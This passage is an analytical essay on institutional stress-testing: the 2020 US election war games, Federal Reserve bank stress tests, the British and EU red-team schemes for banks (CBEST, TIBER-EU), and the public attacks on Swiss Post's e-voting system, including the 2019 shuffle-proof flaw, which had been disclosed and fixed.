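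Trump did contest the result, allege fraud, put pressure on state officials and urge Pence to reject electors. The games were less accurate about how other people would behave. In one, the team playing Attorney General William Barr had mail-in ballots seized to stop the count. In December 2020 the real Barr said publicly that the Justice Department had found no fraud on a scale that could have changed the outcome. Republican officials in the games mostly went along with the Trump team, whereas Georgia's Republican secretary of state refused to "find" votes and Pence refused to reject electors. The organisers had deliberately left out legal strategy, but courts mattered a great deal and rejected nearly all the campaign's lawsuits. None of the published game summaries includes a crowd breaking into the Capitol.

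The project recommended that officials, journalists and civic groups plan for a long count and prepare the public for a result that might not come on election night. The report acknowledged that many organisations were already doing this, so it is hard to tell how much the games themselves contributed.

### Did the games lead to the Electoral Count Reform Act?

Congress passed the Electoral Count Reform Act in December 2022, and its provisions closely match several moves in the games. The act states that the vice president's role in the count is purely ceremonial. It makes the governor, or another official named in advance by state law, responsible for certifying a single list of electors, and it provides for quick court review. States must also appoint their electors under laws made before election day. An objection now needs the support of a fifth of each chamber, up from one member of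 each.

The resemblance is poor evidence of influence. The project's report never recommended amending the law on counting votes, although it asked Congress to limit presidential power more generally. It also drew on existing scholarship, including the term "margin of contestation" from the law professor Edward Foley, who had already published two books on disputed elections and presidential voting. Congress had the report for five months before January 2021 and did not change the law. Susan Collins, the Republican senator who led the negotiations over the Act, said that it took the breach of the Capitol to show how urgent reform was.

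The events of January 2021 therefore explain the Act's timing, and probably its passage. The games may have helped some people recognise what was happening, but there is no sign that they influenced Congress. A rehearsal can identify a gap in the law years before anyone exploits it without persuading legislators to close it.

### Objections to the election games

Players' own politics can affect how they play a role. Nobody in the real Trump campaign played for the Trump team, and people who expect the worst of a politician will tend to play him that way. Four games in which the Trump team contested the result are therefore far from independent observations. The organisers replied that they had recruited from both parties and chosen players with experience of similar roles. Such experience helps players understand how a campaign works, but a Republican who opposes Trump may share a Democrat's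 assumptions about him. The organisers conceded that they could not tell whether the teams' refusal to compromise was a guide to real behaviour or a product of rules that rewarded partisan moves. They also suspected that news from the same month had influenced the military's caution in the games.

A scenario can show that a sequence of events is possible and where the rules would fail, but not how likely the sequence is, because the planners choose the starting point. The project blurred this distinction when it assessed "with a high degree of likelihood" that the election would bring legal and political chaos. It had other grounds for that prediction, including Trump's own statements, and the prediction came true. But the games could not show how likely the chaos was, and the organisers elsewhere called the worst outcomes "far from a certainty".

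The angriest critics said publishing the report was itself dangerous. Judicial Watch's *The Militant Left's Plan to Disrupt the 2020 Presidential Election* (2020) presented the exercise as a plan by the left to seize power. Gatestone Institute's *How to Steal an Election* charged that the report taught political allies how to disrupt the vote. The Biden team's extreme moves in the third game gave both criticisms some basis. Brooks replied in a newspaper article, excerpted on Election Law Blog, that identifying the most serious risks might be the best way to avert them.

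Brooks has the better case that the report didn't teach anyone an attack. Any lawyer can already see a gap in a public statute, and several states had sent competing electors in 1876. Only legislators can close such a gap, and they can hardly do it in secret, whereas someone who finds a computer security flaw can report it privately and wait for the repair. The risk of provocation is more serious. A detailed story about one party stealing an election can deepen the distrust that makes a disputed result dangerous, though nobody has measured whether this one did.

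Conservatives later adopted the method. The Heritage Foundation (2024) describes a Transition Integrity Project that took the earlier group's name, held exercises in June 2024 and reported in July. Its stated aim was also a fair and peaceful election whose result citizens would accept. In the same months, the Brennan Center for Justice, a liberal-leaning policy institute, ran exercises on how a president might abuse the powers of office. Comparing rival exercises can expose the assumptions in each, but a single game with committed supporters of both candidates would do this more directly, because each side could object when the other portrayed it inaccurately.

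### Stress tests that set a bank's capital

Unlike these exercises, the Federal Reserve's annual stress test of large US banks requires action on the result. It uses computer models instead of role-players. The Fed writes a severe recession scenario, and the models estimate how much each bank would lose. In the 2025 scenario, unemployment rose to 10% and house prices fell by a third.

The key measure is a bank's capital ratio, which is roughly the shareholders' money available to absorb losses, divided by the bank's assets weighted for risk. The Fed turns the test result into a "stress capital buffer":

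buffer = the larger of 2.5% and (fall in the capital ratio during the test + one year of planned dividends, as a share of risk-weighted assets)

Suppose a bank's capital ratio falls from 12% to 8.5% in the test and its planned dividends equal 0.5% of its risk-weighted assets. Its buffer is 3.5% + 0.5% = 4%. Every large bank must also hold a minimum of 4.5%, so this bank needs 8.5%, plus a surcharge if it is one of the largest. If its actual ratio drops below that level, it faces automatic limits on dividends, share buybacks and bonuses. Van Loo found that this kind of consequence is missing when government agencies test themselves.

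Banks have a strong interest in how the Fed calculates the stress test result because it costs them money. For years the Fed only partly described its models so that banks could not tailor their holdings to them. In December 2024 several banking and business associations sued, arguing that the public should be able to comment on models that set binding requirements. In October 2025 the Fed proposed to publish the models and invite comments on both the models and the scenarios. Fed governor Michael Barr voted against the plan and warned that it would weaken the test. In February 2026 the Fed decided to keep banks' existing buffers until it could take public comments into account.

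Outsiders cannot find errors in a model they cannot see, and an error can force a bank to hold billions of dollars it doesn't need. But a bank that knows the model can improve its result without becoming safer, by moving into assets whose risks the model underestimates. If many banks do this, they will all be exposed to the same underestimated risks. Publishing the models is easier to justify if the scenarios stay hard to predict, since a bank then cannot prepare for one particular recession.

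Supervisors in several countries arrange for hired attackers to test whether an intruder could shut down a bank's payment system. They test this separately from loan losses because even a perfect model of those losses would not reveal such a weakness.

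## Simulated cyberattacks on banks by order of their supervisors

Since 2014, British regulators have arranged for hired attackers to try to break into the country's most important financial firms. The attackers target the live systems that customers rely on, and the staff who defend those systems get no warning. The Bank of England runs the scheme, called CBEST, with its Prudential Regulation Authority and the Financial Conduct Authority. The European Central Bank (ECB) published a similar framework, TIBER-EU, in 2018 for authorities across the European Union to adopt.

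Both schemes use threat-led penetration testing, in which testers imitate the criminals or hostile states most likely to target a particular bank. They may deceive an employee, exploit a software fault and misuse a supplier's access in a single attack to reach something important, such as the payment system. An ordinary penetration test, by contrast, often examines one system in isolation.

### Choosing targets and attackers

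A CBEST test begins with a letter from the regulator. According to the Bank of England's 2024 guide for participants, *CBEST Threat Intelligence-Led Assessments*, the regulator then picks services to test whose failure could threaten financial stability or seriously harm customers. The bank proposes the systems that support each service, and the two sides agree what the attackers should try to do to them. Under the ECB's *TIBER-EU Framework* (2025), the bank instead lists its critical functions for the authority to approve. For each system, the bank also sets at least one "flag", an objective for the attackers to reach, such as the ability to alter data.

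In both schemes, the bank cannot quietly leave out its weakest system. The British regulators evidently think some banks would want to do so. Their guide tells testers to report any bank they suspect of excluding vulnerable systems, warning its security staff about the test or pressing for favourable findings.

The bank appoints a small control team to manage the test. Nobody else at the bank except senior management knows about it. Some members of the team are at the top of the chain through which the bank handles security incidents, so they can stop a colleague from calling the police about a simulated attack. This can help keep testers from being jailed, as two were in Iowa. Participants refer to the bank by a code name.

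Next, a threat intelligence company studies the bank as an attacker would, looking for leaked data, exposed servers and other information that could help an intruder. It also works out who might attack this bank, why and how, and turns the answers into scenarios. In CBEST these specialists must consider malicious employees and compromised suppliers as well as outside hackers. Having people who study attackers write the threat model, rather than the bank's own computer staff, reduces the risk of mirror-imaging.

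The intelligence company still knows less than a determined criminal could learn, because it has only about ten weeks in CBEST and about four in TIBER-EU, and it has to obey the law. A bank's internal network is especially hard to learn about legally, so the bank may supply information that a patient attacker could have found.

### Attacking live systems

The testers attack the bank's working systems, not copies of them. This could crash a system or expose customers' data, so the control team can halt the test at any time. The testers report their progress to the control team and the authority, usually every week.

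TIBER-EU contracts forbid testers to blackmail, threaten or bribe employees. In CBEST, testers may stop at the point from which they could have launched a destructive attack. These limits are sensible, but they keep testers from finding out whether a clerk would accept a bribe. Testers can still examine what would happen afterwards by playing a corrupt insider with a real employee's user profile, which the bank can give them.

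The control team can also help testers who get stuck. For example, if they spend five weeks failing to get past a bank's outer defences, the control team might give them an ordinary account on the internal network, which practitioners call a "leg-up". If the testers reach the payment system ten days later, they have shown that the inner defences are weak, but not that an outsider could get in. Both schemes therefore require a record of any leg-ups.

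Sometimes the defenders notice the attack. This is a good result for the bank, but it could end the exercise before the testers reach the systems that matter most. The control team then looks for a way to continue the test in secret, with the authority's agreement. If it can't find one, the testers and defenders may finish the scenario together.

### Joint replay and repairs

When the attack phase of a TIBER-EU test ends, the control team tells the defenders what has been happening. The attackers write a report, and the defenders write their own, listing the steps they detected and the log entries that recorded them. The two groups then go through the attack together, step by step.

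In an invented example, the attackers report that they copied a customer file on a Tuesday night and that nobody stopped them. The defenders find in their logs that the monitoring software did raise an alarm, but that an analyst closed it because the same alarm had gone off by mistake forty times that week. The attackers could not have known this, and without their report the defenders would have had no reason to look at that alarm again. By comparing the two records, the bank learns that it needs to adjust its alarms and that buying more monitoring software may not help.

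After the replay, the teams discuss other routes the attackers could have taken, and may try some of them. Practitioners call this cooperation "purple teaming", because it mixes the red and blue teams. CBEST relies more on interviews with the bank's security staff, and on a workshop where the testers also estimate how much further they could have gone with more time.

The bank then writes a remediation plan. In the EU, the plan must list each weakness with its root cause, the proposed repair, the expected completion date, the person or department responsible and the risk of leaving the weakness unrepaired. British regulators follow the repairs for six to twelve months, or longer if necessary, and ask the bank to confirm when it has finished each one.

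Neither scheme's closing steps include repeating the attack. The joint replay cannot test most of the repairs because it takes place before them. In its report on that year's tests, the Bank of England (2025) advised firms to check that their repairs work in practice and reduce their exposure. Repeating the attack would be the most direct way to do this.

A European test ends with an attestation, in which the authority confirms that the bank followed the required procedure. It lists the dates, the functions in scope, any that the testers did not reach, and whether the bank used its own staff as attackers. Authorities in other countries can then accept the test without ordering another. An attestation does not certify that the bank is secure, and neither scheme has a pass mark. The authority can issue an attestation even if the bank's defences failed completely, and can refuse one if the bank's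 security staff knew about the test, however good its defences are.

### The binding rules in the European Union

TIBER-EU is guidance, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2022/2554* (2022), the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), made the tests compulsory for many firms. DORA has applied since 17 January 2025, according to the ECB's *TIBER-EU SSM Implementation Guide*, written for the large banks that the ECB supervises. Firms subject to the testing requirement must hold a test at least every three years, though the authority may change the frequency.

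The details are in the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025). By default, the following must test:

- banks that authorities have classed as systemically important, either globally or nationally
- payment firms that handled more than €150 billion of payments in each of the previous two years, and electronic money firms above that limit or with more than €40 billion of electronic money outstanding
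- central securities depositories, which keep the records of who owns shares and bonds, and central counterparties, which guarantee trades
- the largest trading venues and insurers.

An authority can exempt a firm if its importance or its risks do not justify a test, and can add firms that are not on the list. The regulation also sets a timetable:

| Step | Time allowed |
|---|---|
| Project plan and code name | Within 3 months of the authority's notification |
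| List of functions and systems to test | Within 6 months of the notification |
| Attack phase | At least 12 weeks |
| Attackers' report | Within 4 weeks of the end of the attack |
| Defenders' report and joint replay | Within 10 weeks of the end of the attack |
| Summary of findings and remediation plan | Within 8 weeks of the authority's confirmation that both reports are complete |

A bank that uses all the time allowed will take more than a year to finish. It may wait more than four months after the attack to submit a repair plan, but it can fix an urgent weakness as soon as the testers find it.

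Under Article 26 of DORA, as published by Springlex (2022), banks that the EU classes as "significant" may use only external testers. Other firms may use their own staff if the authority approves, but must bring in external testers every three tests. The European Commission counts a mixed team of employees and outsiders as internal. An internal team needs a leader and at least two other members, all of whom have worked for the firm or its group's technology provider for the past year. The threat intelligence must always come from an outside company. According to a recital to DORA, reproduced by the law firm Hannes Snellman, internal testers are allowed so that firms can use resources they already have, provided there is no conflict of interest.

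Letting firms use their own staff for two of every three tests is a generous concession, because a firm that tests every three years could then go nine years between simulated attacks by outsiders.

The bank chooses and pays its external testers, but EU rules require the testers to have experience, references and insurance, and the authority can block a choice that does not meet the standards. The Bank of England urges firms to change testing companies between tests and says regulators will question those that do not.

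### What the British tests found

In 2025, the Bank of England and its partners summarised 13 CBEST assessments. The testers had successfully used 469 tactics, an average of 36 per assessment. That year's summary was the first to classify the attackers' methods by MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue that sorts them into stages such as getting in, stealing passwords and avoiding detection.

The total is hard to interpret because the summary omits the number of failed attempts, which is needed to calculate a success rate, and does not show how many of the 469 led to anything important. The total also cannot be compared with earlier ones. The Bank of England's *2021 CBEST thematic findings* (2021) reported over 400 findings at 20 firms, or over 20 per firm, but a finding is a weakness that an attacker might exploit with several tactics, as with a weak password. The rise from about 20 to 36 per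 firm is therefore no evidence that security has deteriorated.

The descriptions of weaknesses are more informative. They changed little from the Bank of England's 2023 report to the Bank of England's 2024 report and the 2025 one:

| Area | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passwords and access | Passwords in accessible internal files; critical servers without a second login check | Weak or plain-text passwords; administrators without a second login check | Weak or plain-text passwords; accounts with too much access |
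| Patching and settings | Insecure settings | Unpatched systems; inconsistent settings | Unpatched systems; inconsistent settings |
| Network separation | Poorly separated company networks | "Flat" networks with few internal barriers | Too little separation around critical systems |
| Monitoring | Missing logs, or logs not kept long enough | Poorly tuned detection; missed data theft | Poorly tuned detection; missed data theft |
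| Staff | Sensitive details in job descriptions and online posts | Staff open to phishing and other deception | The same, plus helpdesks that barely checked who was calling |

Most of these weaknesses are basic. Patching means installing the fixes that software makers release, and the WannaCry attack of 2017 spread through unpatched Windows computers. Separating parts of a network limits the damage an intruder can do.

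The 2023 and 2024 summaries did not list the problem with helpdesks separately. Testers could exploit helpdesks that did little to check users' identities, much as a call centre had helped GAO's invented applicant past a warning. CBEST testers imitate current attackers, and criminals in a group called Scattered Spider have persuaded helpdesk workers to reset passwords. The testers may therefore have found the weakness in 2025 because they were looking harder for it, not necessarily because helpdesks had got worse.

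### Why the same weaknesses recur

One explanation is that banks do not learn from these tests. The Bank of England's 2025 report offers some support for this, since the Bank warns there that quick repairs often leave the underlying problem in place. A bank might delete a file of passwords that the testers found without asking why employees needed to keep one. But the explanation depends on weaknesses returning at banks that had already been told about them, and the report does not show how often that happened.

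Some of the repetition may also arise because each annual report describes different firms. If regulators tested a third of all firms each year, the first three reports could look identical even if every firm repaired everything after its test. The number of firms in each round does vary, and the mix includes insurers and asset managers as well as banks. But by 2023 the scheme was nine years old, and the advice to change testing companies implies that some firms have been tested more than once. Firms awaiting their first test could also read the earlier summaries, so a change of participants does not excuse a firm that ignored published warnings about basic faults.

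The explanation most favourable to the banks is that a skilled attacker with enough time will always find something. Imagine a bank with 10,000 accounts, where each account has a one in a thousand chance of having a weak password, independently of the others. The bank would have ten weak passwords on average, and the chance that it had none would be

0.999^10,000 ≈ 0.00005,

or about one in 20,000. Testers with three months to search would probably find one, and "weak passwords" would appear in the annual report even though 99.9% of the accounts were fine. The same reasoning applies to phishing, where one careless click among thousands of employees may be enough.

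The argument that a skilled attacker may always find a way in works less well for network separation and monitoring. These depend on how the bank has designed its systems, and one careless employee cannot undo that design. A well-designed bank should be able to protect its payment system even if an attacker obtains a password. The Bank of England's 2023 report included examples of firms that did well, some of which removed the attackers before they could affect important services.

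Sheer numbers therefore probably explain much of the repetition in passwords and phishing, while persistent problems with networks and monitoring suggest that at least some firms have been slow to make difficult repairs. Firms may have improved at the day-to-day work of collecting and using threat intelligence. They scored relatively poorly on it in 2023 and 2024, but most rated it as their strongest area in 2025. However, firms assess themselves on this measure, and the reports are anonymous, so it is unclear whether the same firms improved.

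### What supervisors publish and withhold

The public can read the rules of both schemes and the British annual summaries, which describe common weaknesses without naming firms. The individual reports are secret. British firms must remove staff names, network addresses and similar details before sharing them, even with regulators. In the EU, the authority may ask for reports without sensitive information. National authorities there are supposed to analyse their results and circulate the main lessons, and may send anonymous findings to a knowledge centre at the ECB.

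Published summaries of the tests leave out the details and the banks' names. A detailed report would give a criminal a tested route into a bank, and repairs can take a year or more. Naming a bank with weak defences might also alarm its customers. Anonymity probably also gives banks less reason to argue for an easy target, since they don't have to fear publicity. A firm that has never been tested can still read the summary and check whether its own helpdesk verifies callers.

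Because the evidence about repairs is secret, outsiders cannot check whether the system works. A customer cannot find out whether a bank repaired what the testers found, and a researcher cannot tell whether supervisors were strict or lenient. Bank supervisors can order a test and press for repairs, but the public has to trust them about the outcome. GAO, by contrast, could publish the results of its tests with false insurance applicants but could not order repairs. The secrecy also makes the scheme a poor test of Van Loo's claim that publicity and consequences lead to better repairs.

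Supervisors could release more data without helping attackers. European summary reports already record which flags the testers captured, how many leg-ups they needed and what the defenders detected. Supervisors could publish yearly totals for each of these, along with the share of weaknesses that testers had also found at the same firm in earlier tests. That share would be strong evidence of whether banks learn from the tests, and publishing it would not identify any bank.

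## Public attacks on the Swiss electronic voting system

Swiss Post, the national postal company, provides internet voting to the cantons, the regions that organise Swiss elections and referendums. Federal rules require it to publish the system's source code and let outsiders attack the system, and anyone can read what they found. Bank supervisors, by contrast, keep the details of their simulated attacks secret.

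The online voting trials began in 2004, and by early 2019 fifteen cantons had held more than 300 of them, according to *Examination of the Swiss Internet voting system* (Fontes, 2025). Fontes wrote the report for the Federal Chancellery, the government office that authorises online voting. Some cantons used a system that Geneva had built, and others used Swiss Post's system, which the Spanish company Scytl had developed.

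### How voters and auditors check a vote

A voter's computer may carry malware that changes the vote before sending it. Individual verifiability lets voters detect this by checking that the server received the vote they intended. Before each vote, the canton posts every voter a paper sheet with a different secret code for each possible answer. Suppose a voter's sheet lists 4821 for "yes" and 7390 for "no". She chooses "yes", but malware sends "no". The server returns 7390, the code for the answer it received. The malware cannot show her 4821 instead because it has no access to the sheet. She sees the wrong code and can then vote by post or at a polling station.

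The check depends on an honest printer, who sees all the codes. Haines, Lewis and colleagues point out in *How not to prove your election outcome* that a printer working with the malware could supply the code the voter expects, whatever vote the server recorded.

Universal verifiability covers what happens after the server has stored the encrypted votes. The server could link these votes to voters, so several computers called mixers take turns shuffling and re-encrypting them before anyone decrypts them. A dishonest mixer could replace some votes, so each mixer must supply a zero-knowledge proof, which shows mathematically that the votes coming out are the same as the votes going in, without revealing how the mixer rearranged them.

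Under the usual definition, any member of the public can check these proofs, and they expose cheating even if every server is dishonest. The Swiss version is weaker because it relies on auditors to check the proofs and assumes that at least one server-side component is honest. When Swiss Post held its first public test in 2019, a system with only individual verifiability was allowed to serve up to half of the electorate. Swiss Post was applying for permission to offer a system with both kinds of verifiability, which could serve everyone.

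### The 2019 test

Swiss Post published the source code on 7 February 2019. More than 3,000 people took part in the public intrusion test, which ran from 25 February to 24 March. People had to accept a non-disclosure agreement to get the code through official channels, though copies soon circulated elsewhere. The agreement barred them from publishing a weakness until 45 days after their last exchange with the owners about it.

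In *Ceci n'est pas une preuve*, Lewis, Pereira and Teague (2019) reported on 12 March that a mixer could change votes and still produce a proof that passed every check. They had never enrolled in the test. They downloaded an unofficial copy of the code and asked colleagues with official access to confirm that it was genuine. Thomas Haines of the Norwegian University of Science and Technology and Rolf Haenni of the Bern University of Applied Sciences had each found the same flaw independently.

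### The commitment flaw

The proof relies on commitments, which work like sealed envelopes. A mixer writes down a number, seals it and hands over the envelope before it learns which questions it will have to answer. If it could change the number afterwards, it could fit its answers to the questions. In the simplest version of the scheme, the envelope is

C = g^r h^m

where m is the hidden number, r is a random number that disguises it, and g and h are public. All the arithmetic is modulo a large prime, meaning that only the remainder after division by that prime counts. To open the envelope, the mixer reveals m and r, and anyone can recalculate C.

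This fixes m only if nobody knows the number x for which h = g^x. Someone who does know x can claim that the envelope held a different number m' by replacing r with r' = r + x(m − m'):

g^r' h^m' = g^(r + x(m − m') + xm') = g^(r + xm) = g^r h^m = C.

A small example modulo 23 shows this at work. Take g = 2, whose powers repeat after eleven steps, so that exponents count modulo 11. With x = 5, h is 2^5 = 32, which leaves 9. A mixer that commits to m = 2 with r = 3 gets

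C = 2^3 × 9^2 = 8 × 81 = 648, which leaves 4.

To pretend that it had committed to 7, the mixer calculates r' = 3 + 5(2 − 7) = −22, which is 0 modulo 11. Then 2^0 × 9^7 = 4,782,969, which also leaves a remainder of 4, so the mixer can open the same envelope as either 2 or 7.

With numbers this small, anyone could find x by trying eleven exponents. Swiss Post's system used a 2,048-bit prime, far too large for such a search. But no search was needed, because the software produced its public numbers by raising a known number to a random exponent. Each mixer did this for itself, so the secret exponents were in its memory, and security depended on the mixer deleting them, which a dishonest mixer could decline to do.

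### What the flaw allowed

Lewis and colleagues published a working demonstration with four votes, each written as a prime number representing the chosen option. The votes 2, 2, 3 and 7 went into the mixer, and 2, 3, 3 and 7 came out. One vote had changed from option 2 to option 3, which put option 3 in the lead, but the accompanying proof still passed verification.

The trick is easier to follow with a small number as the challenge, the unpredictable question that the mixer has to answer. Suppose the challenge is 2. The four votes going in then get the weights 2, 4, 8 and 16, and the verifier raises each vote to the power of its weight and multiplies the results:

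2^2 × 2^4 × 3^8 × 7^16 = 2^6 × 3^8 × 7^16.

The votes coming out must give the same product when the mixer applies the same weights in its shuffled order. The altered votes fail with the honest weights, since 2^2 × 3^4 × 3^8 × 7^16 is a different number. But they would pass with the weights 6, 0, 8 and 16, because the forged vote's weight of 4 is moved to the first vote. One part of the proof checks that the committed weights are a rearrangement of 2, 4, 8 and 16, and another checks that the products match. A mixer that has the secret exponents can treat the same envelope as holding the honest weights in the first part and the false ones in the second.

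The real check works on encrypted votes, so the random numbers used to encrypt them have to balance as well. The cheating mixer therefore needs those numbers for every vote it manipulates. It could get them from malware on voters' computers, or guess them if the computers generated them badly. Lewis and colleagues also described a second attack, in which the last mixer didn't need the random numbers. That attack could move votes only under particular settings, for example if the ballot allowed several choices and one option's code matched a number used in the encryption. Without those settings, the last mixer could still single out unwanted votes and invalidate them.

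Neither attack gave an outsider a way into the system. Swiss Post stressed in *Error in the source code discovered and rectified* that an attacker would have needed control of its secured infrastructure and help from several insiders, and noted that no canton had used this version in a real vote. Both points are true, but the first is a weak defence. Universal verifiability is meant to protect the result when someone has taken control of the servers, so a proof that fails in that situation adds little. Swissinfo's *Hackers uncover 'significant' flaw in Swiss Post e-voting* reported that the Federal Chancellery declared that the system did not meet the legal requirements.

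The researchers saw no evidence that anyone had planted the flaw, though they said a competent saboteur would also have made it look like an accident. Swiss Post admitted that the error had been known since 2017 and that Scytl had not fully corrected it. Lewis and colleagues found no mistake in Scytl's formal proof that the system was secure, but the proof assumed that the shuffle was sound and did not cover how the software chose its public numbers.

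The fix is to derive these numbers from a public formula, so that no one has a secret exponent, and to have every verifier check that the mixer used the formula. Swiss Post and Scytl adopted a standard method for doing this. Lewis and colleagues considered the method appropriate but had not seen the new code.

More flaws followed within two weeks. The second flaw also affected universal verifiability, and would have let someone make valid votes invalid without the proof revealing it. Swiss Post replied that it would have noticed during counting because the system does not accept invalid votes, according to Swissinfo's *Additional flaw found in Swiss Post e-voting system*. Haines and colleagues then showed that individual verifiability could fail too. The voter's computer has to prove that its encrypted vote matches the codes it requests. It generates the challenge for that proof by scrambling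 the statement being proved, but the software left out part of the statement. Malware could therefore fix the challenge before choosing the missing part, submit a meaningless vote, and still obtain the codes the voter expected.

One of the weaknesses that Haines and colleagues described was also in the older version, which cantons had been using in real votes since 2016. No canton used either version in the May 2019 referendum or the federal elections that October.

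### Withdrawal and redesign

Geneva withdrew its system in June 2019 and Swiss Post followed in July, which left Switzerland without online voting for the time being. The government had already told the Federal Chancellery in June to redesign the trials with the cantons. According to Fontes, the aims were better systems, effective controls, more transparency, and closer ties with researchers. The Chancellery consulted academics and industry specialists, and its new rules took effect on 1 July 2022.

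Swiss Post published the main components of its next system at the start of 2021, before the rules were in place, and began paying outsiders for confirmed weaknesses, an arrangement known as a bug bounty. Unlike the four-week contest of 2019, the programme has no closing date, and researchers can publish their findings.

The Chancellery also commissioned its own examiners, including Teague, Pereira and Haines, who had found the 2019 flaws. In October 2021 their analysis led Swiss Post's staff to another serious error. The system's components sign the messages they send one another, but some checks confirmed only that a signature was valid, not whose it was. An attacker who controlled the voter's computer, the voting server and one of the control components, which share the work of checking votes, could have passed off a false encryption key as genuine. The voter would have received the right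 codes for a vote that the attacker had made invalid. According to Swiss Post's *Continuous improvement of the e-voting system*, the canton would have discovered the attack when it checked the votes.

On 16 August 2023 the Federal Chancellery announced licences for Basel-Stadt, St Gallen and Thurgau to use online voting in that year's parliamentary elections. Graubünden received a licence in November. Basel-Stadt had already resumed online voting in June after a four-year break, according to the canton's government, the Regierungsrat.

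This history fits Van Loo's argument better than the false applications to the US insurance marketplace did. The law required the test, the findings became public, and the researchers who mattered most chose their own methods. A system that failed because its proofs didn't work could not get permission to serve the whole electorate. This led to a redesign that took four years, whereas GAO found much the same weaknesses in the marketplace after a decade.

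The examiners' later work also has limits. Fontes's team checked 21 requirements for how Swiss Post develops the software and found one minor failure: the company lacked documents on how it protects its development offices, computers and staff. The team assumed that employees told the truth in interviews and that the measures described in security documents were in place and worked. It also recommended fuzz testing, in which a program bombards the software with random input to see what breaks. Fontes's firm had recommended this in an earlier examination, so Swiss Post evidently does not act on every suggestion.

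### Payment by severity

Swiss Post grades each confirmed weakness as low, medium, high or critical, and the payment rises with the grade. In 2024 a critical weakness would have earned CHF 50,000, and a way to manipulate the electronic ballot box without leaving a trace CHF 250,000. Nobody has claimed either sum. By December 2024 the company had listed six findings of high severity:

| Date | Finder | What an attacker might have done | Payment |
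|---|---|---|---|
| February 2021 | Thomas Haines | Narrow down the secret codes, to help hide a changed vote | €7,500 |
| June 2021 | Pierrick Gaudry, Véronique Cortier and Alexandre Debant | Break the secrecy of several votes | €40,000 |
| September 2021 | Ruben Santamarta | Interfere with the setup of a vote through malware on a USB stick | €15,000 |
| October 2021 | The government's examiners, with Swiss Post's staff | Invalidate a vote without the voter noticing | None |
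| August 2023 | Florian Moser | Run a cryptographic command twice, had other safeguards not prevented it | €10,000 |
| December 2024 | Abdel Adim Oisfi of the firm Shielder | Run commands on the system that prepares voting cards | €8,000 |

The five payments come to €80,500, about a third of the roughly €246,000 that the programme had paid by July 2026, according to *Ensuring greater security* (Dauner, 2026). The programme's payments to that date are only slightly more than the current top prize of €230,000 for a single finding, so it has been cheap for Swiss Post.

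A reward based on severity encourages people to look for serious harm, but it pays nothing for a careful search that finds none. Someone who spends three months reading the shuffle proof and concludes that it is sound has produced useful evidence but earned no money. Commissioned examiners do not face this problem, because the government asks them to read the proof whatever they find. Swiss Post also decides the severity of each finding after its own analysis, so it determines how much it pays for reports of its own mistakes. But it publishes the findings and its reasoning, so other specialists can object.

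### The tests of 2024 to 2026

Alongside the permanent programme, Swiss Post invites the public to attack a copy of the running system for a few weeks each summer.

| | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dates | 17 June to 3 July | 28 July to 24 August | 6 to 24 July |
| Internet addresses that connected | 6,923 | 2,600 | 5,479 |
| Reports | 4 | 26 | 85 |
| Outcome | One finding, of low severity | No reports on cryptography or source code; 16 classed as informative, 10 rejected | Six findings: one high, one medium, four low |
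| Paid | CHF 4,500 | €500 | About CHF 38,000 |

The 2024 finding was a suggestion for improving communication between servers. According to Swissinfo's *Hackers find only minor issues with Swiss Post's e-voting system*, the finder received CHF 1,500 for the report and a CHF 3,000 bonus for being first. The only payment in 2025 went to a tester who noticed that five failed login attempts of a certain kind block a voting card, even if someone repeats the same failed message. Swiss Post replied in *Results from the 2025 public intrusion test* that it had intended this behaviour and would explain it better in the specification.

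The most serious finding of 2026 could have affected the voting server's availability, which might have left people unable to vote for a time. *Hacker test passed* (Dauner, 2026) reports that it did not endanger votes already cast and stresses that nobody found a critical weakness.

These results are weak evidence that the system is secure, because the number of internet addresses is a poor measure of how hard anyone tried. Swissinfo reported the 6,923 addresses as 7,000 ethical hackers, but one person can use many addresses, and many visitors may have looked at the login page and left. The rule of three puts an upper limit of about 3/n on the success rate after n failed attempts, but it doesn't help here because nobody knows how many separate attempts there were or whether they resembled what a hostile state would do.

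The number of confirmed vulnerabilities rose from none in 2025 to six in 2026 after Swiss Post changed the test conditions, so the increase doesn't show that the software got worse. For the first time, the company switched off some of the network protections around the system, and it gave 20 selected testers a chance to examine the system in more depth. It has not said how many of the six findings came from these testers. The change is a good reason to doubt that the low counts of earlier years reflected the quality of the voting software alone, since some testers may never have got past the outer protections to reach it. Like the "leg-up" that a bank can give its testers, removing these protections makes a test less realistic but shows what an intruder who got through them would find.

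### Why expert readers found what the crowd missed

The 2019 flaw was almost invisible to anyone attacking the system from outside. A mixer that holds a secret exponent but never uses it behaves exactly like one without it. The proofs pass, and no server crashes or leaks data. To exploit the weakness, an intruder would have had to know it was there and take over a mixer. But in the source code, the fault takes up a few lines, which a reader who knows the theory behind the shuffle can recognise as dangerous.

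Few people have that knowledge, and adding more testers without it achieves nothing. Suppose, using invented numbers, that five of 3,000 testers understand the proof and that each of them has an even chance of spotting the flaw. The chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − 0.5^5 ≈ 97%.

Adding another 3,000 testers who don't understand the proof would not change this figure, but losing the five specialists would reduce it to zero. Three groups found the same flaw independently within weeks, which suggests that it was not especially hard for people with the right training to see.

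The bug bounty shows a similar concentration of skill. Swiss Post's *Results from the bug bounty programme, update 31 December 2021* (2021) covers 18 reports from the last four months of that year. Swiss Post accepted ten of them. Seven came from Santamarta, a security researcher who had spent a long time studying the code, and one came from Haines. Those eight earned €27,250 of the €27,600 paid. The other two concerned the server infrastructure, which a crowd of outside attackers can probe most easily, and earned €350 in total.

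Expertise is only part of the explanation. Scytl employed specialists, somebody had already identified the error in 2017, and the code that Swiss Post published in 2019 had been through certification. Because the code was public, people with no stake in the product could see that the repair was incomplete. Haines and colleagues credit the federal rule that required publication, and they note that many countries use the same supplier without publishing their code. One of the flaws was also in a system used for a state election in New South Wales.

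A public test is still useful because it can find misconfigured servers and checks a running installation, which may differ from the code that experts read. The 2019 contest also drew attention to the code, though it is hard to tell how much of that attention came from the code's publication instead. If Swiss Post had to choose, the record since 2019 strongly favours open code, permanent rewards and commissioned expert reviews over a few weeks of mass attack. All six high-severity findings listed up to December 2024 arrived outside the summer tests of 2024 and 2025, which produced none.

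### The Basel ballots that nobody could decrypt

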